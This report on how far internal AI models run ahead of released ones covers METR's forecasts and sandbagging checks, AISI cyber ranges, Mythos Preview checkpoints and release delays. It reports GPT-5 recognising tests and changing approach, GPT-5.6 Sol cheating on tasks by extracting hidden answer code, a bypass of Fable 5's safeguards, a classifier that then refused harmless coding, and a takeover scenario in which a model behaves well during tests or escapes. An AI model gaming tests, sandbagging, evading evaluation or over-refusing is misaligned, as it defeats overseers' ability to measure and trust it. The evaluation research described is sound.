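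A proof also gives little evidence about a model's other skills. A model that is far ahead in mathematics may be only slightly ahead in skills such as planning laboratory work, where answers are harder to check. An evaluator worried about biological weapons would learn from the October papers that OpenAI had a stronger model, but not whether it was more dangerous in that field.

It can also be unclear how much of a proof is the model's own work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the Navier–Stokes problem with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. Willison (2026) reports in *On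 the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data but, by Buckmaster's account, did not answer the question about training. The proof is correct either way, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model could do alone if the model had learned from their drafts. This doubt applies less to the October results because there are many of them, in many fields.

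Outsiders can't infer from a developer's silence that it has no capable unreleased model. OpenAI's internal model was just as capable in the last days of August as on 5 September, but the company had not yet tried it on Navier–Stokes, and it says that the rumours were part of the reason it did. Nor does a company's failure to solve a problem internally show that its next model will fail too. When Brown discussed the August results, he added, "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)", and a newer model solved one about five weeks later.

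Outsiders may also lose this source of evidence. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about its October release, has asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. The group objects that researchers cannot examine the systems behind the proofs. If developers agreed, mathematicians might have more time to absorb existing results, but the public would know less about how advanced internal models are.

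### How large the gap usually is

People close to the work disagree about how far internal models tend to be ahead of released ones. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's olympiad team, told Axios in July 2025 that the gold-level model was "actually very close to the main Gemini model" that customers already had. A month later, Ashwin Acharya, an independent researcher, and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in AI Frontiers that companies increasingly keep systems in-house that are considerably ahead of their public ones.

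Acharya and Delaney argued mainly from incentives. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer if competitors cannot buy it, and that advantage grows as the models improve. They thought the gap between released and unreleased models could widen, and that companies might never release some important systems. Their opening example was OpenAI's olympiad model.

One reason to expect a smaller gap is that an experimental model may be slow, expensive to run and awkward to use, so the developer's own staff may prefer the finished product for most work. Luong's remark also fits the finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach the gold-level score with a good checking procedure. But the public Deep Think, as Google sold it, scored about ten points lower than the internal version, so "very close" describes the underlying models better than the results customers could get from them.

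The four cases with usable dates give a rough idea of the lag.

| Result from an unreleased model | Date | Later public model that may match it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 35 points at the IMO | 21 July 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI, ten open problems | 1 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | About 1 month |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | 5 September 2026 | Perhaps GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 10 weeks or more |
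| Anthropic, 3-SAT | 16 October 2026 | Perhaps Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 3 weeks or more |

These cases suggest that the gap between unreleased and released models has, if anything, shrunk in months since 2025. OpenAI has said that it wants to release its strongest mathematical model rather than keep it as a private advantage. The gap in ability has changed less. At the latest pace of growth in time horizons, a ten-week gap corresponds to a factor of about 1.6, not far from the factor of two for a seven-month gap at the older pace. Time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so the comparison with mathematics is loose.

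The four cases are also a poor sample because companies chose to publicise them. Developers announce a result when it is far enough ahead of the public models to attract attention, which makes the typical gap look larger than it is. They can also keep a model secret for as long as they like, and the gap between that model and the public ones would never appear in the table. Acharya and Delaney were most worried about models that automate AI research, and developers have much less reason to publicise those than models that prove theorems.

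## METR's forecasts for the models after GPT-5

METR has tried to estimate an upper limit on what unreleased models could do, including those developers keep secret. It measures a model that the developer lets it test, then estimates how much better the developer's next models could be. In August 2025 METR applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5. In November it did the same with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and its forecast included a figure and a date that could be checked against later tests.

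### The GPT-5 evaluation

METR evaluated GPT-5 for three weeks, and OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. METR also thought GPT-5 was unlikely to mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development or manage "rogue replication", which means acquiring and keeping the resources to run without human control. METR expected these conclusions to hold for later models if they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3.

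METR judged that GPT-5 was far from capable enough to pose the risks it was considering. The main evidence was GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The figure for o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes, so GPT-5 was in line with the long-term trend. In its full report on the model, METR wrote that its concern would rise if the 50% horizon exceeded about 40 hours or the 80% horizon exceeded about 8 hours. The top of GPT-5's interval was about a ninth of the 40-hour level.

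METR also considered whether its tests had missed something. It found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and was confident that these failures were genuine, so faulty tasks alone did not explain the model's limits. It then looked for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. But people who read some of the reasoning saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly identified METR's exact task. METR accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have beaten these checks, but thought this would take an unlikely leap in ability. It asked OpenAI for background information to rule out such a leap.

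METR's conclusion about later models was modest and had no date. GPT-5's time horizon was 1.5 times o3's, and another improvement of that size would give a horizon of only about 3 hours 20 minutes. METR later acknowledged that defining the limit by the size of the improvement risked circularity, since nobody could tell in advance when OpenAI would exceed it. In November, METR switched to defining the limit by a period of calendar time.

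### The assurance checklist

METR needed some facts that only OpenAI had. It put its questions into an "assurance checklist" and used OpenAI's answers as part of the evidence. The first three rows of the table come from the August evaluation. METR used them again in November, when it added the last two. The right-hand column shows what a false answer would have meant for METR's conclusions.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI stated | Consequence if false |
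|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Low scores could reflect suppression, and harmless-looking reasoning would be weak evidence against sandbagging |
| The model was not much better at sandbagging or sabotage than earlier ones | Its measured abilities fitted the trend in effective training compute, and there was no particular reason to think its reasoning harder to monitor than METR assumed | The model might have faked its results without METR noticing |
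| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and of no undisclosed technique that would drastically improve them | The true time horizon could be far longer than the measured one |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical work | The model could have tampered with the evidence behind the other answers |
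| The assumptions behind METR's projection were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | The projection could start too low or rise too slowly |

An upper bound depends most on the third assumption, and the wording of that assumption changed. In August OpenAI stated that it knew of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. In November it stated that it had shared any such techniques with METR, so some may have existed. Both statements cover only techniques that OpenAI knew about and that made a drastic difference, so both could be true even if several moderate improvements added up to a large one.

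METR did not verify the answers and assumed that they were true. This is a serious weakness, because they all came from one company with an interest in the result. The checklist was still better than having no answers, and METR said it was much more confident than it had been in its earlier pre-deployment evaluations. A specific written statement is also harder for a company to explain away later than a general assurance that its model is safe.

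None of the published answers covers whether OpenAI already had a stronger model than GPT-5. In August 2025 it did, at least in mathematics, since its experimental olympiad model had reached a gold-medal score in July. METR could therefore be right about GPT-5 and still know little about OpenAI's best internal model.

METR also recognized that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because staff could have used the model, and thieves could have stolen its weights, before METR got access. It concluded that evaluators should assess such risks before or during training, or leave a margin for further development.

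### The projection from November 2025

METR calculated that margin explicitly for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and treated the model as an on-trend improvement on GPT-5. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. A day later, METR learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published version, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

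To project forward, METR used a *bootstrap*, a way of estimating uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from existing data. Each sample gave a slightly different horizon H for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a slightly different doubling time d for OpenAI's models over the past few years. METR then extended each sample along its own exponential trend. If t is the time since the model's release, the projected horizon is

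H × 2^((t + 60 days)/d).

The extra 60 days allow for the release lag, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model that long before the public did. METR chose this figure before OpenAI told it anything about the true lag, and later received confidential information that made it more confident in its final bound.

METR used the 97.5th percentile of the projections as its upper bound for each future date, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. It believed most other ways of doing the calculation would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours for its risk assessment. Both figures are upper bounds, and METR published no central estimate or lower bound.

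A rough central range can be reconstructed from two trends METR had described. Five months from release plus the 60-day allowance makes about seven months of growth. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, the horizon would reach about 5.4 hours on the long-term trend, which doubles every seven months, and about 9.1 hours on the more recent trend, which doubles every four. To reach 20 hours in the same period, OpenAI's models would have needed to double their horizon every 2.4 months, so the bound allowed for a good deal of acceleration.

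METR also checked whether its starting point was too low. It had marked 14 of 385 runs as failures because the model had cheated, and it had found seven tasks with apparent faults. Counting the cheating runs as successes and dropping those tasks raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes. From there, seven months of growth at the faster trend gives 17.7 hours, which is still below the 20-hour bound.

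### Why METR considered 20 hours safe

A model with a 20-hour horizon would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR expected its horizon for 80% success to be about a quarter as long, or around five hours. Speeding up AI research tenfold would probably require automating almost all engineering, because reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR thought a model this unreliable could not automate that much.

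METR also expected real-world performance to lag behind test scores. Models that solved hour-long programming tasks had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In a trial it ran with early-2025 tools, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI than without it.

These are sensible reasons to think that 20 hours was below the danger level, but they do not show exactly where that level is. The argument about reviewing code also weakens as models become reliable enough for people to stop checking their work closely. The 40 hours in the GPT-5 report was only a rough figure. A bound of 20 hours was still useful in 2025 because it was half that figure, but a bound close to 40 hours would have required a much better idea of what a dangerous model looks like.

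### Testing the projection on Mythos Preview

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR warned that results in this range were too unstable for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

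This result was outside the scope of the forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models, but it is a useful check on whether the bound would have held for the industry. The estimate of 16 hours is above the calculated bound of 13 hours 25 minutes but below the more cautious 20 hours, and the interval includes both, so the result does not clearly refute the forecast. A finding of "at least 16 hours" could refute an upper bound if the minimum were reliable and high enough, but it could never confirm one, because the true value might be much higher.

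METR's enlargement of its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 also complicates the comparison. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new set and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Raising the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by the same percentages gives a range of about 15 to 21 hours. Mythos Preview is just above the bottom of that range and well below the top.

METR had reason to expect measurement problems. In November 2025 it combined the best performance of any model on each task into a hypothetical "composite" agent to find the longest horizon its tests could measure. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15.6 hours without the faulty tasks, so the forecast's upper bound was already near the limit of what METR knew it could measure. The enlarged task set helped, but by February 2026 METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated too. People had timed only five of its 31 tasks of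 eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimates. The horizons also depended on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) calculated in March that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%.

Other people's estimates for Mythos Preview show how little the tests constrained the upper end of its time horizon. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* estimated 33.8 hours for the version Anthropic launched, based on Anthropic's internal capability index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested 87 hours. Both estimates are far above METR's bound, but they are indirect.

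OpenAI's own models should have been a better test of the forecast. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
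|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, cheating counted as failure | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, cheating counted as success | 3.8 hours | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

By METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol was below the April bound two months after the bound's date, so the forecast held. But METR did not consider any of the three figures for this model robust. It judged the model's capability partly from benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and partly from the long-term trend. That may be the best available approach, but the result cannot independently test the trend because METR used the trend to interpret it.

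### The institute's revised cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a clearer break from trend in its data. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

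The revision alone roughly doubles a one-year forecast. With a doubling time of eight months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and with 4.7 months it grows by a factor of 5.9. An organisation that planned its defences in November 2025 around the eight-month figure would have underestimated the next year's progress by about half, even if Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had never appeared.

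AISI had checked that its February estimate did not depend on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range was a poor guide to the next two models, because the check tested only how well the trend fit past data, and a trend that fits past data may not continue.

AISI's tests could show that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, but not by how much. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI did not know whether the results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI had tested first.

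Mythos Preview had much less effect on the software trend. Using METR's data for 80% success, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months without the model and 4.0 months with it. A simple calculation with METR's 50% horizons also suggests a small effect. On the enlarged task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes when Anthropic released it in late November 2025, and METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. At that pace, the best horizon would have reached about 15 hours by 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The measured minimum of 16 hours is close to that, though the true value may have been higher.

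A model can therefore be roughly on trend in software and well above trend in cybersecurity, so a forecast based on general programming tasks is of limited help in anticipating unexpectedly strong performance in a narrower skill.

### Extrapolation as a method

METR's forecast had a date, a number and a stated procedure, so others could check it and find its weaknesses. Few other arguments about unreleased models can be checked this way. The forecast also limited how long the safety argument could be relied on. If the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes kept doubling every four months after April 2026, it would pass 20 hours in a little over two months, and METR would need a new evaluation by then.

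Extrapolating trends has sometimes predicted AI progress better than detailed reasoning about how AI works. Early in 2025, there were plausible arguments that much larger-scale reinforcement learning would cause a sudden jump in programming ability. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that such a jump might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. There was no very large jump, though progress that year was faster than the historical average, with a doubling time of about 135 days instead of 210.

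METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The harder problem is choosing whether to extend the slow trend since 2019 or the faster one since 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that nearly all had been too low. Most forecasters expected the time horizon for 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still looked on track in October.

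According to Todd, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. By that account, the mistake was to give recent data too little weight. METR partly avoided it by including a range of growth rates and using the top of the resulting distribution. A bound can still hold despite an error that would make a central forecast badly wrong, but a wider bound is less informative.

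In contrast to Todd's result, Epoch AI found that most median survey predictions for the end of 2025 were fairly close to the outcomes. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, for example, and the best score was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median prediction was 20 percentage points too low. Cybersecurity is also the field in which AISI's trend later stopped holding.

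METR's forecast applies only if there is no major algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. A new training method could therefore make the forecast useless without proving it wrong. This is a large gap in a safety argument, because an unreleased model is most likely to be far ahead of the public ones when there has been a breakthrough. METR said it hoped to use developers' plans in future to judge how likely such changes were and to detect them early.

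AI itself can also change the pace of improvement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If OpenAI's pace had also doubled just after the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, cutting the doubling time from four months to two, the central projection for April 2026 would have been about 22 hours instead of 9, slightly above the 20 hours that METR had considered safe.

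## Claude Mythos Preview: two versions under one name

Claude Mythos Preview was one of the models that broke AISI's cybersecurity trend. In spring 2026 the institute tested an early checkpoint of the model and then a newer one, which did better. For several weeks people compared Mythos Preview with its rivals without saying which version they meant, and some of their conclusions applied only to a version that Anthropic's partners never received.

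### The early checkpoint and the April version

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Selected partners got a later version when the company announced the model on 7 April. Several outside evaluators had tested earlier checkpoints. The Decoder reported that METR, for instance, tested an early version in March.

Other outside testers gave an early snapshot an unpublished machine-learning problem and counted how many of the solution's five key insights it could rediscover. According to Anthropic, it found four, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. An experienced research engineer would probably need several days to a week to find and test the same four. The testers had little time, which limited how many experiments the model could run. For that reason, and because the snapshot was early, the result is best treated as a minimum for the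 April version.

Anthropic had the same timing problem in its own safety work. Its biology trials, in which experts question the model or volunteers attempt tasks with its help, take too long to repeat on every snapshot. The company ran them on an earlier snapshot without safeguards, after automated tests suggested it was about as capable as the final model in the areas that mattered for risk. It ran the automated tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score.

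Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate an upper bound. The argument for using the earlier snapshot in the trials is weaker. Mythos Preview was at or near the maximum score on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests, and two versions can both reach the maximum while one is considerably more capable. Anthropic also acknowledged finding oversights late in the evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model.

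### AISI's two rounds of tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks in which an AI agent has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early checkpoint completed The Last Ones, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

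The early checkpoint never completed Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing parts of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that evaluators may need to revise their estimates of what the best models can do even when no new model has come out. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, so a larger computing budget probably does not explain the improvement, though it may explain some of the difference between the two versions of OpenAI's o3.

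| Result | Early checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, completed | Never | 3 of 10 | Never |

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-protected company. They have no defenders who respond to an attack, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against better defences.

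### What ten attempts can show

An increase from three successes to six looks large, but ten attempts per version are too few to establish it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large between two equally capable versions. Together the two checkpoints completed The Last Ones nine times in 20 attempts. If those nine successes were distributed at random, the probability that exactly three would belong to the early checkpoint is

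C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) ≈ 0.15,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Including the cases with even fewer successes for the early checkpoint raises the probability to 0.185. Counting equally large differences in the opposite direction doubles it to about 0.37. Two equally good versions would therefore differ by this much in more than a third of such comparisons.

The early checkpoint succeeded three times, so the newer one would have needed nine successes for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average number of steps completed is a more sensitive measure because it also includes progress made in failed attempts.

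Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives every model except the newer checkpoint a score of 0 out of 10 on Cooling Tower. If the early checkpoint also had ten attempts, the difference between its zero and the newer checkpoint's three has a p-value of about 0.21. An exact test that combines the two ranges, comparing the versions within each, gives a p-value of about 0.07. A real improvement is therefore likely, but AISI's ranges alone do not establish it.

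A risk assessor also needs to know whether a version can do the task at all. The newer checkpoint can, whatever its exact success rate, because it completed the task three times. The early checkpoint might also be able to, since ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Treating the first result on Cooling Tower as an upper bound would therefore have left very little margin for error, even for the version that AISI had tested.

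### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI reached a firmer conclusion by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index, with a variant of the method behind its general capabilities index. It fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025 and estimated how far ahead of that line each model was when it came out. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5.

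The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview therefore equalled roughly three or four months of ordinary progress in cybersecurity, although the intervals are so wide that it could be much smaller or larger. This is far more than the three weeks dprkay estimated from a general index, so evaluators should not use such an index to decide whether an early checkpoint is close enough to the final model in a particular dangerous skill.

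Epoch AI's index also has weaknesses. Some of the scores came from the developers, and Epoch AI read others off published charts. It had to estimate the highest achievable score on two benchmarks that contain impossible or poorly described tasks. It also left out the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower because AISI had not published an average number of steps. The index may therefore understate the April version's lead.

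Most of the index also concerns *exploit development*, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models at finding flaws, which is a separate skill. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic's partner programme included up to $100 million in free usage, so much of the rise could reflect extra searching. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already checked, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The model's main advantages in finding flaws seem to have been fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

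### How the two versions confused the debate

On 5 May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* presented GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. It cited AISI's results on The Last Ones, which were then 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's later post gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The comparison was fair to the early Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI had tested, but Anthropic's partners were using the stronger April version. A journalist could hardly have known this, because AISI's first post did not mention that it had tested an early checkpoint.

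The mistake mattered because defenders were relying on Anthropic's lead. According to Axios, Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. If GPT-5.5 had caught up within a month, organisations that maintain important software had far less time to repair it than Anthropic's estimate had led them to expect. Some sceptics instead concluded that Mythos Preview had never been especially dangerous, because OpenAI had released a comparable model without causing a catastrophe.

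Epoch AI found a second cause of the confusion. On many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two models, both scored near the maximum that flaws in the questions allowed, so the April version could be much better than GPT-5.5 without scoring much higher. Newer, harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed the difference.

The claim that Anthropic's lead would be short has held up better than the evidence given for it. On 26 June, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that its new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens. This is only one benchmark, and OpenAI ran the test itself. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol could not produce a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself, whereas Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview could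 find and exploit unknown flaws in major browsers, though the set-ups may have differed. Even so, six months now looks too long for at least part of the lead.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, mainly because the model could find and exploit *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Defenders can use this ability to repair software and attackers can use it to break in, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. The company's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale.

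The partners received access through Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme for securing important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme began with roughly 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company added about 150 more organisations on 2 June. Anthropic may not have been entirely free to expand the programme faster. Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report from late April that the White House had urged the company not to broaden access, for national security reasons.

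Anthropic also wanted time to build safeguards. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said it hoped to eventually offer models of this class to everyone, but first needed better ways to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Willison, a software developer who would also have to wait for access, considered the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

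### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the order covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The firm called the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

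Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

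Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so outsiders cannot compare the government's evidence with Anthropic's.

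The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce". By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but users found that Fable 5 also refused harmless coding requests more often.

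### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6 was released, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

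OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names with the government. The difference matters because an executive order of 2 June set out a voluntary arrangement in which companies could give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models (Fortune, 2026). Quartz (2026) concluded that a government-curated customer list went beyond this.

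The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restrictions. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), OpenAI scheduled the general release for the following day.

OpenAI objected to making such limits routine, saying they keep the best tools from customers, including people who defend computer systems. But it also gave its own reasons for a phased release. GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI thought benchmarks could miss some ways people might use the model or combine it with other tools. It might therefore have staggered the launch even if the White House had not asked, though probably with more customers and less government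 involvement.

### How much the delays added to the gap

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written around the time of the GPT-5.6 preview, treats all three cases as examples of the same mistake. It argues that delaying public release widens the gap between internal and public models unless the company also slows development and internal use.

Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for 42 days when the company announced it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the lag formula gives a hidden factor of about 1.3 for a general release that day. The public waited another 63 days for Fable 5, which raised the factor to about 1.9. To keep it at 1.3, Anthropic would have had to slow its progress so that time horizons doubled only every nine months.

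| Model | Who limited access | Period without general access, 2026 | Days | Multiplies the hidden factor by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April to 9 June | 63 | 1.49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 12 June to 1 July | 19 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | 26 June to 9 July | 13 | 1.09 |

By this measure, Anthropic's voluntary delay mattered considerably more than the government's two interventions. The Fable 5 case, which the essay calls a delay, was also a withdrawal, because the public had already used the model for three days. The calculation assumes that each model would otherwise have been on general sale throughout, which is doubtful for GPT-5.6.

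The gap also appeared in cybersecurity tests. On CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, while the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6%. An outsider who tested only Opus 4.8 would have seen a little over half the restricted model's success rate.

### The case against delay

The essay's main concern is that a future AI system could take control, either for goals of its own or on behalf of a few people. In the essay's scenario, a company first uses a model internally to automate AI research. That model helps build a more capable successor, which becomes dangerous once the company releases it. A rule that applies only to public release would come too late, because the successor's goals depend on the model that did the research, so the decisive error happens before any release test. A sufficiently capable successor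 might also behave well during the test or escape from the company altogether.

A wide gap would make such an error harder to notice. Governments and the public would know less about what AI could do, outside safety researchers would have weaker models to study, and the company would have a larger advantage over everyone else. The author therefore recommends against delaying a release unless development and internal use slow as well. For models that can almost automate AI research, the author would have companies release each one before using it for that research.

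The author thinks that giving a model to selected partners captures only a few of these benefits. Project Glasswing supports this to some extent, because its partners were limited to cybersecurity work. Epoch AI also warns against treating reports from these partners as neutral, since Anthropic had given them free usage.

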